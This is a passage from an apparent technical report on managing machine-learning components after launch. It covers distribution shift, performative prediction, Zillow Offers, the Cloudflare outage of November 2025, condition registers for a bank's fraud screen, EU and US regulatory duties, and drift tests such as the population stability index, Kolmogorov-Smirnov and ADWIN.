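*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an enlarged version of the study, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were again the most common type. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones, which suggests that a company can't rely on buying a robust model. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places and describes the underlying difficulty: when P(Y|X) changes, the old data may contain little information about the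 new relation between X and Y.

These results are hard to apply to a component that ages in one place, because nearly all the shifts are between locations. The only shift over time in the table caused the smallest loss, and most of that loss came from P(X). Seven years in one place may change the meaning of a census record less than a move from California to Puerto Rico does. The figure of 87 percent therefore doesn't carry over to ageing.

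P(Y|X) does sometimes change over time, though. During the pandemic, for example, a given credit score went with more missed payments than before. The forum classifier is probably another example. Its AUC was below 0.5, which means the questions it ranked higher tended to do worse than the ones it ranked lower. A change in the mix of questions could also cause this, but a change in what attracts engagement is a simpler explanation.

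The effect of a shift in the inputs can depend on what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service that predicts cancellations from users' activity. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If a database fault fills some activity counts with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but cancellations don't rise. A tester who lowers the activity figures before launch has to decide whether to raise cancellations as well, and the right decision depends on what will cause the real drop, which hasn't happened yet.

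### Components that change their own data

Besides outside factors, a component itself can cause the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

Suppose that 6 percent of a certain group of borrowers default when everybody pays the same basic rate. The bank then starts to price by risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest by enough to add 0.4 points to the group's default rate. (These numbers are invented.) Then

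actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The bank trains its model on loans from before the new pricing, so the model predicts that 6 percent will default, which matches the default rate in the held-out loans. Once the bank sets interest rates based on this prediction, 8.4 percent default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 8.4 percent, and raises interest rates again, after which 9.36 percent default. With repeated retraining, the predictions and outcomes converge at 10 percent, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

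Perdomo and colleagues call such a meeting point performatively stable. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a case Z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when somebody uses the model to make decisions. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over D(θ*)

In the example, retraining on loans that the bank priced with the 10 percent model gives the 10 percent model again. This makes the model stable, but a stable model isn't necessarily the best one. If the bank had kept its prediction at 6 percent, 8.4 percent of the borrowers would have defaulted, and the average squared error would have been about 0.078, compared with 0.090 for the stable model. The old prediction would have been 2.4 percentage points too low, but the error would still have been smaller because there would have been fewer defaults, which are hard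 to predict individually.

Retraining doesn't always converge. In the example, the gap shrinks to 40 percent of its size with each retraining. If each predicted point added more than one point to actual defaults, the gap would grow. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes similar results for other settings, including generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges only if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results similar to those on stability for retraining language models.

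This is mostly theory. The experiment in the 2020 paper started from real data but simulated how people would respond, so a lender can't learn from it whether the factor is 0.4 or 0.01. Feedback itself is plausible in many processes. For example, criminals change their methods when a filter blocks them, and the customer service agent in IBM's example approved more refunds after earlier approvals led to good reviews.

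Historical data can't contain these responses because it was collected when the company made its decisions differently. A pilot can reveal some of them. The bank could apply the new pricing to a few hundred randomly chosen borrowers and compare their defaults with everyone else's. A pilot is less useful for responses that depend on scale, since criminals have little reason to study a filter that covers 1 percent of payments.

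### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. A model trained on more than 100 million home valuations predicted the prices. In *To get the most from your company's A.I. investment*, a commentary in Fortune, Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) blame this model for the failure of the business. They say it couldn't keep up with the pandemic housing market and led Zillow to buy more than 7,000 overpriced houses. By the end of 2021, Zillow had closed the business, cut a quarter of its staff and written down more than $500 million on its remaining homes. If the write-down covers those 7,000 houses, it comes to about $70,000 per house.

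A model that lagged behind the market does not fully explain Zillow's losses. American house prices rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, so such a model would have bid too low, and Zillow would have lost purchases to other buyers instead of overpaying. To lose money on resale, Zillow must have forecast higher prices than it later got, for example by assuming that a boom would continue after it had begun to slow.

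Bidding policy can turn even an unbiased forecast into a loss. A company might forecast prices $20,000 too high for half of all homes and $20,000 too low for the other half, then offer each owner the forecast price minus its own costs. If 30 percent of owners accept the offers that are too high and 10 percent accept those that are too low, the company overpays by an average of $10,000 per home it buys. A held-out test on all homes would show an average error of zero and miss the problem, even if the market never changed, because the company's offers determine which homes it buys. A larger safety margin would reduce the loss, but the company would buy fewer homes.

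Renovation capacity determines how far ahead the model has to forecast. If a shortage of builders stretches the time between purchase and sale from three months to six, the company sells after the period its forecast covered. This can happen even if neither the model nor the housing market has changed.

Candelon and colleagues give no figures for Zillow's bids, safety margin or renovation times, so we can't tell from their account how much each contributed. The number of homes clearly made things worse. Errors about single houses, such as overlooking a damp cellar, tend to average out over 7,000 purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every purchase. A hundred million valuations provide plenty of evidence about defects in individual houses, but they include only the housing market turns that occurred during the years they cover.

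### The pandemic

The pandemic is a clearer case of an external change, and it shows how a sensible stress test can go wrong. A lender testing for a recession before 2020 would probably have assumed that people would lose their jobs, miss payments and end up with lower credit scores. Many people did lose their jobs, but income support and postponed payments kept scores up, so the lender would have tested for input drift in the wrong direction.

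Later problems came from borrowers whose scores made them look safer than they were. To foresee this, a tester would have had to imagine a recession, a generous government response, and the effect of that response on what a credit score means. Each is easy to imagine separately, but the result depends on how they interact, as in the fraud example.

The credit data describe borrowers and don't show how many banks' models got worse. A bank that tightened its lending rules in response to the news may have lost little, even if its model's predictions were poor.

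### Kind, size and timing

Many changes turn out to be harmless. Holzinger and Colletti also trained models to sort scientific abstracts by subject, and on abstracts from later years most models' AUC fell only about 3 points from its initial 97 to 98 percent. The vocabulary that identifies a subject evidently changes slowly. The rise in defaults at LendingClub between 2013 and 2016 hardly affected how well the models ranked borrowers, so a lender that used only the ranking would have picked the same applicants.

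Some harmful changes follow the calendar. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over 365 days in models of flight delays and patient waits, although the original data showed no obvious seasons. Training one weather model on three months of data instead of twelve made the error peaks higher. Cai and Ye improved their models by adding the date as an input, encoded to represent trends and cycles. A company with several years of records can look for such patterns before launch. The forum classifier's decline was also smooth enough to project, but only by someone who had already watched it for some months or repeated the exercise on older data.

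Stress tests can catch failures if someone thinks of the right test. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a model that detects eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Results varied more between versions on these images than on the ordinary test. A clinic that planned to buy this camera could have learned of the problem in advance. For the kidney model, a stress test also pointed to a simple remedy, which was to train the model without the time of day. That version did equally well on held-out records. But success on one stress test was often a poor guide to success on another, so a model that works with a new camera may still fail when the patients change.

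The kinds of change that might occur are the most predictable part of the risk. People who know a process can list most of them, such as a new product, an expiring rule or a new type of fraud. The list will have gaps, and the pandemic suggests that it will often miss combinations of changes. Leest and colleagues note that tests before launch depend on failure modes that someone listed during design.

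The loss can be predicted before launch for some changes but not for others. If only the case volume or the cost of an error changes, the expected loss formula gives the new loss. If the mix of inputs changes, reweighted test data give a fair estimate, as long as they include enough of the cases that will become common. If P(Y|X) changes, the old data contain no examples of the new relation between X and Y, so the tester has to make them up.

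The timing of a change is the hardest part to predict, unless the date is fixed in advance, as with holiday packaging or the end of the student-loan grace period. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to anticipate gradual change. They saved copies of a model trained on successive months or years and used them to predict the next one, either by averaging the copies or by extrapolating from the most recent change between them. The tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and classifying land use from satellite images. No method consistently did better than using the latest model.

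The language models in these experiments were small, with at most 770 million parameters, but Madaan and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on size. Without an assumption about how the world changes, past data are compatible with any future. The bank in the fraud example can calculate what a doubling of fraud would cost. It can only guess how far detection would fall if criminals changed their methods, and it cannot calculate when they will.

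## Writing down conditions, limits and responsibilities before launch

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, changed the access permissions in one of its databases. Within half an hour, many of those websites were showing error pages (Cloudflare, 2025). One of Cloudflare's filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and nobody had changed that model.

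The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request on which it bases the score. A database query rebuilds this file every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new bots. The query asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. Before the change it could see only one database with such a table. Afterwards it could also see the database that held the underlying copies, so it listed features more than once. The file normally contained about 60 features, the software that reads it had reserved memory for 200, and the new file exceeded that number. (The company describes the file as having doubled in size, but 60 features would have had to more than triple to pass 200.)

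Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that passes requests along. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

A crash is easy to notice. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customer traffic. The wrong scores produced no error messages, so if every customer had been on the older version, the first sign might have been complaints. Even so, at 13:05 engineers moved two internal services back to an older proxy, because a meaningless bot score harmed those services less than a crash.

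Finding the cause took much longer than noticing the crash. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause, and at 14:30 they replaced it with an earlier one.

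A written record of dependencies could have prevented this if it had included the assumption that the query sees only one database. The database team could then have checked the query before changing the permissions. But the bot team would have had to know that it was making this assumption, and people rarely write down an assumption that has always held. A limit on the number of features would have been more reliable because it works whatever the cause. For example, the software could have rejected any file with more than 80 features and kept the previous one.

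Cloudflare already limited the file to 200 features, but it did so to save memory, and its newer proxy crashed when the file exceeded the limit. A limit therefore also needs a sensible response to a breach. Even then, a limit on the number of features would not catch a file with 60 wrong ones. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as customer input, add switches for turning software features off quickly, and review how each part of the proxy fails.

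### A register of conditions

A company can keep such a record as a table, with one row for each boundary condition and for each property of the data that the component relies on. Each row needs six entries:

1. The condition, described so that two people would measure it in the same way.
2. Its reference value, meaning the value during testing and not the one in the business plan.
3. The limit at which the approval lapses.
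4. The source that shows the current value.
5. The owner, a named person who watches the value.
6. The action due when the value reaches the limit.

The table below lists the conditions, limits and responsibilities for the fraud-screening bank. Its numerical limits are based on an assumed maximum tolerable loss of $600,000 a month, compared with $499,500 at the baseline. The table uses job titles in place of names.

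| Condition | Reference value | Limit | Source | Owner | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment volume | 1.0 million a month | 1.10 million | Daily count in the payment system | Head of payments | Add review shifts |
| Fraud rate | 0.5% | 0.62% | Confirmed fraud plus customer claims | Head of fraud | Add review shifts, reset the flagging threshold |
| Share of fraud flagged | 80% | 75% | Customer claims compared with past alerts | Model owner | Switch on extra blocking rules, look for the cause |
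| Share of legitimate payments flagged | 1% | 1.19% | Reviewers' verdicts | Model owner | Reset the flagging threshold |
| Review capacity | 15,000 a month | 13,100 | Completed reviews and staff rota | Fraud operations manager | Borrow trained staff, review the most suspicious payments first |
| Cost per missed fraud | $400 | $500 | Ledger of losses after recoveries | Finance | Reset the flagging threshold |
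| Recall of payments | Possible within a day | Any change | Notices from the payment network | Payments compliance | Approve again before the change takes effect |
| Input fields | The tested fields and definitions | Any field missing, duplicated or redefined | Automatic check of every file | Data engineering | Keep the last good file, alert the model owner |
| False alarms by customer group | About 1% in each group | 2% in any group | Reviewers' verdicts by group | Compliance | Investigate, release those payments faster |

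When an approval lapses, the bank needs a new decision to keep running the component as before. Switching the component off is usually the wrong response. With no screening, the bank would miss all 5,000 frauds and lose $2 million a month, so the register has to name a better alternative, and someone has to check in advance that it works.

The best owner is often someone outside the team that built the model. The head of payments knows about a move to instant payments months before it shows up in loss figures, and the fraud operations manager knows when reviewers resign. An owner also needs enough authority to carry out the action. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against offering an organisational chart as proof that people oversee an AI system. It wants a named reviewer, decision authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of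 what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The limit for customer groups depends on what the bank considers fair and what the law allows. The bank can't derive it from its total loss, because the total doesn't show differences between groups.

### Deriving limits from a tolerable loss

Companies often choose limits out of habit, for instance an alarm whenever anything gets 10 percent worse. At the bank, this rule would be too loose for some conditions and too strict for others. A 10 percent fall in the share of fraud flagged would put the loss well above the tolerance. A 10 percent rise in the cost of a missed fraud would leave the loss well below it, so the alarm would waste people's time.

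To derive a limit from the tolerable loss, the bank puts that loss into the formula and solves for one condition while holding the others at their reference values. Take the share of fraud flagged. False alarms cost $99,500, which leaves $500,500 for missed fraud, or 1,251 frauds at $400 each. That is 25 percent of the 5,000 frauds in a month, so the component has to flag at least 75 percent:

5,000 × (1 − d) × $400 + $99,500 = $600,000, so d ≈ 75%

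For payment volume and review capacity, the bank also has to include the reviewers' limit. It can do this in a spreadsheet by trying values until the loss reaches $600,000. The limits in the table are rounded to the safe side, and reaching any one of them alone puts the loss between about $587,000 and $600,000.

The tolerable loss is a business decision, but it should not exceed what the best alternative would cost. If the bank still has older screening rules that would cost it $700,000 a month, it has no reason to keep running the component once the component costs more than that.

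A limit also has to leave time to act. Suppose payment volume grows by 2 percent a month and hiring and training a reviewer takes three months. Volume will pass 1.10 million in about five months, and if the bank starts hiring only then, the reviewer will be ready three months late. A warning at 1.03 million would give the bank enough time. For conditions that change overnight, such as a payment network's rules, the bank has to rely on announcements for its warning.

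The source must be precise enough to show that a value has reached its limit. If the bank uses a sample of 200 frauds to estimate the share flagged, chance can move the result by five or six percentage points in either direction, so the bank can't reliably tell 80 percent from 75. If it uses all 5,000 frauds in a month, the margin shrinks to about one point, but customers may report some of those frauds only weeks later. The bank can choose a stricter limit or find a faster source. If it can do neither, it should record in the register that nobody will notice a breach in time, because those approving the component need to know this.

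### Testing combinations before launch

Like sensitivities measured one at a time, limits derived one at a time don't account for conditions changing together. The table has six numerical conditions that affect the bank's loss, which form 15 pairs. For every pair, the loss exceeds $600,000 if both conditions reach their limits together, ranging from about $661,000 to $830,000. The loss is highest for payment volume and fraud rate, which could plausibly both rise in the weeks before Christmas.

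With all six conditions at their limits, the loss is about $1.66 million. If each condition moves only a quarter of the way to its limit, the loss is about $647,000, although every condition in the register is still within its limit.

Making every limit strict enough to prevent this would cause constant false alarms. A better solution is to add a row for the estimated loss itself. The bank recalculates this estimate every month from the current values of all the conditions, and the approval lapses if the estimate exceeds $600,000. The separate limits are still useful because some values are available daily and each has an owner who can act on it.

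A formula can test only the behaviour someone has put into it. It would not have revealed that Cloudflare's newer proxy crashed on a long file while the older one returned zeros. To find such behaviour, the bank has to change the conditions in a copy of the whole process. It could replay a past month with 10 percent more payments and 13 percent fewer reviews, keeping the real arrival times so that Friday evenings are as busy as usual. It could also send the component an empty file, a duplicated file and one with amounts in cents instead of dollars.

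The rehearsal should include the actions too. The bank should switch on the extra blocking rules and count how many honest customers they stop. It should also load the last good file and time how long this takes. If the actions for the fraud rate and payment volume both rely on the same spare reviewers, a combined test will show that the bank can't carry out both at once.

### What published guides offer

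Guides from two research organisations could help a company check whether its register is complete. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn, is an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors. It treats "control of dynamics" as a separate risk area under each of fairness, transparency and reliability. An assessor first analyses the risk and sets objectives, then chooses criteria for meeting them. The measures come next, sorted by data, AI component, embedding (the software around the component) and operation. The assessor then gives an overall judgement.

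Under this structure, the bank has to ask about change several times. Its component could stay reliable overall while becoming unfair to one group, or keep its error rates while an interface change stops reviewers from seeing why it flagged a payment. Sorting the measures also prevents the common mistake of answering every question about change with a plan to retrain the model. But Poretschkin and colleagues note that quality criteria depend heavily on the application, so a company still has to work out its own numbers.

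The other guide, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), is report NIST AI 800-4 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also draws on 87 papers, which the team collected by starting with 23 and following citations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements by theme, and the team applied the same themes to excerpts from the papers.

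They found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after launch, but little agreement on how. Best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. The difficulties they list include detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered infrastructure, and getting information from other firms about data, model components and incidents. Experts haven't settled who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work to automate, so a company can't expect to copy its reference values and limits from a standard.

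This method can show which problems practitioners face but not how common they are. It doesn't give, for example, the share of companies that launch a component without recording a baseline. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI. Rao and colleagues note that automated monitoring is older for traditional machine learning, so a bank with an ordinary fraud model probably has more established tools to choose from.

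Their six categories of monitoring are still a useful check on the register. The categories are whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. The bank's table has no row for security, so the bank could add one for signs that criminals are sending small test payments to learn what the component lets through.

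### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties on "high-risk" AI systems, but they do not yet apply in practice. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the core rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

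The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. *Article 72* in the European Commission's edition requires a provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, and *Recital 155* in the same edition extends this to other devices and software. A model like Cloudflare's depends on such connections. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan.

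Article 72 seems to have no practical effect before December 2027, although the amendment doesn't postpone it by name. The article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the later dates for the high-risk rules.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out the duties of deployers. A deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or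 distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. A financial loss to the deployer alone doesn't trigger this duty.

This leaves a gap for boundary conditions, because the provider writes the instructions, usually without knowing how many cases a deployer will handle or how many reviewers it has. A deployer that follows them exactly may never check its own review capacity. Banks and other financial institutions count as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial law, so their registers have to fit those rules first.

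Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for credit, because many loans default only after years, and the lender needs the old inputs and scores to investigate what changed. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

Only some components count as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems used to assess a person's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The lender's default model would therefore fall under the high-risk rules and the bank's fraud screen would not, although it can lose just as much money.

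Systems already in use before the European Union's high-risk rules start to apply can also remain exempt. Under the amendment, they come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 and never changes its design could therefore avoid the duties even if its applicants change completely, because this kind of drift does not change the model's design.

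It is less clear what happens if the lender retrains the model on new data. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the related question of when a modification counts as substantial, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. If retraining did bring a model under the high-risk rules, some firms would have a reason to delay retraining that their customers need.

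### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

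Under the new guidance, banks monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data or market conditions change. This is nearly a full list of boundary conditions, but it omits review capacity and connected software. If results stay outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The regulators let each bank set its own thresholds, so limits derived from a tolerable loss would fit the guidance well.

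The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. A register helps with this if each condition has the same name across all of a bank's components. If a credit bureau reports a faulty score, as in the Equifax case, the bank could look up every component that uses the score, from new loans to card limits, instead of waiting for each team to find the fault.

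The guidance isn't binding. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. For models it considers immaterial, a bank may only need to list them, monitor how they perform and watch for conditions that would make them material, such as a small pilot growing into a main product.

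SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and too quick to change. It therefore covers a bank's fraud model but not a language model that answers customers. The bank still has to choose suitable controls for such a language model, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the general expectations for risk management still apply. The regulators have announced that they will request comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July 2026, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

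### When supplier and user are different firms

Suppose the bank buys its fraud-screening component from a supplier. The bank knows its payment volume, its review capacity and what a missed fraud costs it. The supplier knows what data it used to train the model and which weaknesses it found in testing. Neither firm can calculate the risk alone, and each may assume that the other is monitoring it.

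For high-risk systems in the EU, the user will have to monitor the system, report on it and, if necessary, suspend its use, while the provider will have to collect information and keep the system compliant. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a user takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially. For example, a bank would take on these duties if it bought a credit model and sold it to smaller banks under its own brand.

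After such a change, the European Union's amendment requires the original supplier to give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Firms that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. Free and open-source parts are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Suppliers can be fined for breaching these duties.

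In the US, the principles of SR 26-2 also apply to purchased models. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators acknowledge that a vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model and keep checking its results. A vendor's assurance that the model works doesn't replace the bank's own comparison of alerts with confirmed fraud.

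Because the EU's high-risk rules exempt fraud detection and the US guidance isn't binding, the bank has to settle most of this in its contract with the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to disclose the conditions under which it tested the component, and to give notice before it changes the model, the input fields or the meaning of a score. Notice is especially important for language models, which suppliers may update without involving the user. The contract should also give the bank the right to return to an earlier version and state how quickly the supplier must respond when a limit is breached.

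The bank should keep the authority to stop relying on the component, since it pays for the missed frauds and can act without waiting for a diagnosis. Cloudflare's customers were in a similar position on 18 November. A shop that blocked bots could have set its own limit on the share of visitors it turned away and planned to suspend the blocking rule if that share suddenly jumped. For shops on the older proxy, this would have let real customers back in within minutes, while Cloudflare's engineers were still looking for an attacker.

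## Detecting change in inputs, outputs and the process itself

The fraud-screening bank learns what its component missed when customers complain, which can take weeks. A lender may wait years for a default. Neither firm can count its component's errors until these true outcomes, called labels, arrive. Meanwhile, each can monitor the incoming data, the outgoing scores, the order in which staff and software handle each case, and the conditions in its register.

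It makes sense to set up the checks in that order, starting with whether the incoming data are valid. A broken data feed changes the distribution of the inputs, and changed inputs usually change the outputs, so a team that starts with the outputs will get alarms it can't interpret. Monitoring the boundary conditions doesn't depend on the other checks, so a bank that already has a register can start on the first day.

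### Valid data first

A validity check compares each file or record with a fixed rule. The bank might require that every field is present, that no payment appears twice, that amounts are in dollars and that today's file has about as many rows as last Tuesday's. These rules require little statistics, and a failure usually points to a particular fault. At Equifax, each wrong value looked plausible on its own. A rule that the scoring date must equal today's date would have exposed the error within a day or so instead of after three weeks.

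A failed check doesn't show how much damage the fault does. Leest and colleagues note that a failed join between two tables can empty a group of columns with little effect on a model, while slightly outdated values in another column can greatly reduce its performance. Engineers often use drift and data quality measures in place of measured performance, although both correlate only weakly with performance losses.

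In *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025) linked validity checks to drift detection at a steel maker. Their system scores incoming data for qualities such as completeness and timeliness, and trains only on data above a minimum score. It also measures the distance between the distribution of recent data and a reference distribution, and updates the model when this distance passes a threshold. They report a 12 percent improvement in model performance and predictions in a quarter of the time. These figures are for the whole system, applied to a single process involving a vacuum pump used in remelting steel, and don't show how much the checks contributed.

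### The population stability index

Once the data are valid, the next step is to compare their distribution with the one in the reference conditions. Banks mostly do this with the population stability index. The lender first sorts its reference cases into groups, such as credit-score bands, and records the share q of each group. It then finds each group's current share P and calculates

index = sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P ÷ q)

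Suppose the low-, medium- and high-risk bands made up 50, 30 and 20 percent of borrowers, and now make up 40, 30 and 30 percent. The low-risk band contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or 0.022. The medium band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The index is the sum, about 0.063.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) attribute these limits to a text by Lewis and treat them as a rule of thumb, a kind of limit they consider hard to justify statistically. The limits do not depend on what a change costs. Suppose, for example, that the default rates in the three bands are 2, 5 and 12 percent, and that the lender gives everyone the same terms, so its losses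 follow the overall default rate.

| Situation | Shares of the bands | Default rates | Index | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50/30/20 | 2/5/12% | 0 | 4.9% |
| More high-risk borrowers | 40/30/30 | 2/5/12% | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| Fewer medium-risk borrowers | 64/10/26 | 2/5/12% | 0.27 | 4.9% |
| Every band defaults more | 50/30/20 | 3/8/18% | 0 | 7.5% |

The index is highest where the default rate hasn't changed and lowest where it has risen most. A lender using the customary limits would investigate the harmless change and miss two increases in defaults, one of 20 percent and one of more than 50 percent.

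The limits also don't adjust for the number of cases or groups. With three groups and 100 current cases, the index exceeds 0.06 by chance about one time in twenty, so 0.063 could well be noise. With 10,000 cases, it rarely exceeds 0.0006 by chance, so 0.063 is certainly a real change. If a small lender uses ten groups and has 100 cases, the index will exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even when nothing has changed. The index becomes infinite if a group appears that wasn't in the reference data, such as a new product type.

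du Pisanie and colleagues discuss several alternatives. One is the overlap, the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group, which for the shift to 40/30/30 is 90 percent and is easy to explain to a manager. Another is the largest relative change in any group's share, here 50 percent, which the lender compares with a limit of its own. The more it stands to lose from a bad scorecard, the lower it sets that limit. They also propose a weighted effect size and suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. For the same shift it comes to 0.15, so this rule of thumb would raise an alarm where the customary one would not.

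### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Grouping hides changes within a group. For inputs measured on a scale, such as payment amounts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids groups altogether. The analyst takes a reference sample and a current sample and calculates, for every amount, what share of each sample lies at or below it. The test statistic D is the largest gap between these two shares. At the usual 5 percent level, the gap is significant if

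D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the samples. With 1,000 cases in each, D has to exceed 6.1 percentage points. With 100,000 in each, it only has to exceed about 0.6 points. If 40.0 percent of last month's payments were below $50 and 40.7 percent of this month's are, the test reports a significant change.

"Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a large business, hardly any input has exactly the same distribution two months running, so with enough data the test will almost always find something. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that was half male and is now 50.5 percent male. With 100,000 customers, the test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, a strong rejection of stability, though they expect most practitioners to consider the change trivial. (They treat the original shares as exact, which makes the test more sensitive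 than a comparison of two samples.)

The test also requires values with a natural order. Application channels such as branch, website and phone have none, so the lender needs the stability index or the overlap for that input.

### An adaptive window for streams

Both methods compare two fixed samples, and somebody has to choose the period they cover. A window of a day reacts quickly but is noisy. A window of three months is stable but mixes old cases with new ones after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a method that chooses the length of the window from the data. It works as follows:

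1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point in turn, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If for any split the averages differ by more than chance plausibly explains, drop the oldest data and compare again.
4. If no split shows such a difference, keep everything and wait for the next value.

The window grows while nothing changes, and the estimate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks until it contains mostly data from after the change, and its start then gives the change's approximate date. The user sets only the sensitivity.

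The bank could record a 1 for each payment its component flags and a 0 for each one it doesn't. If fraud doubles, as in Scenario A, the share flagged rises from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. With a month of earlier payments in the window and a common sensitivity setting, ADWIN would need about a day's worth of payments to detect the rise (roughly 20,000 to 45,000, depending on the version of the formula).

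Trying every split is slow, so ADWIN stores old values in increasingly large groups and keeps only the sum and variance of each. Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues found in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* that a standard version still spent about 98 percent of its running time on the comparisons, and they built faster versions for streams of millions of values per second. The bank doesn't need these versions because it receives a payment only every 2.6 seconds on average.

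A more relevant weakness is that ADWIN compares averages. If nearly all payments used to be about $80, and now 90 percent are $20 and the rest are $620, the average is still $80. ADWIN applied to the amounts could miss this change, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would detect it at once.

### Outputs

The same tests work on a component's outputs. The bank can track the share of payments flagged, the distribution of the scores and the share of scores close to the threshold. It then monitors one output instead of dozens of inputs, and that output reflects each input in proportion to how much the model relies on it. A simple output check would have caught the zero bot scores from Cloudflare's older proxy.

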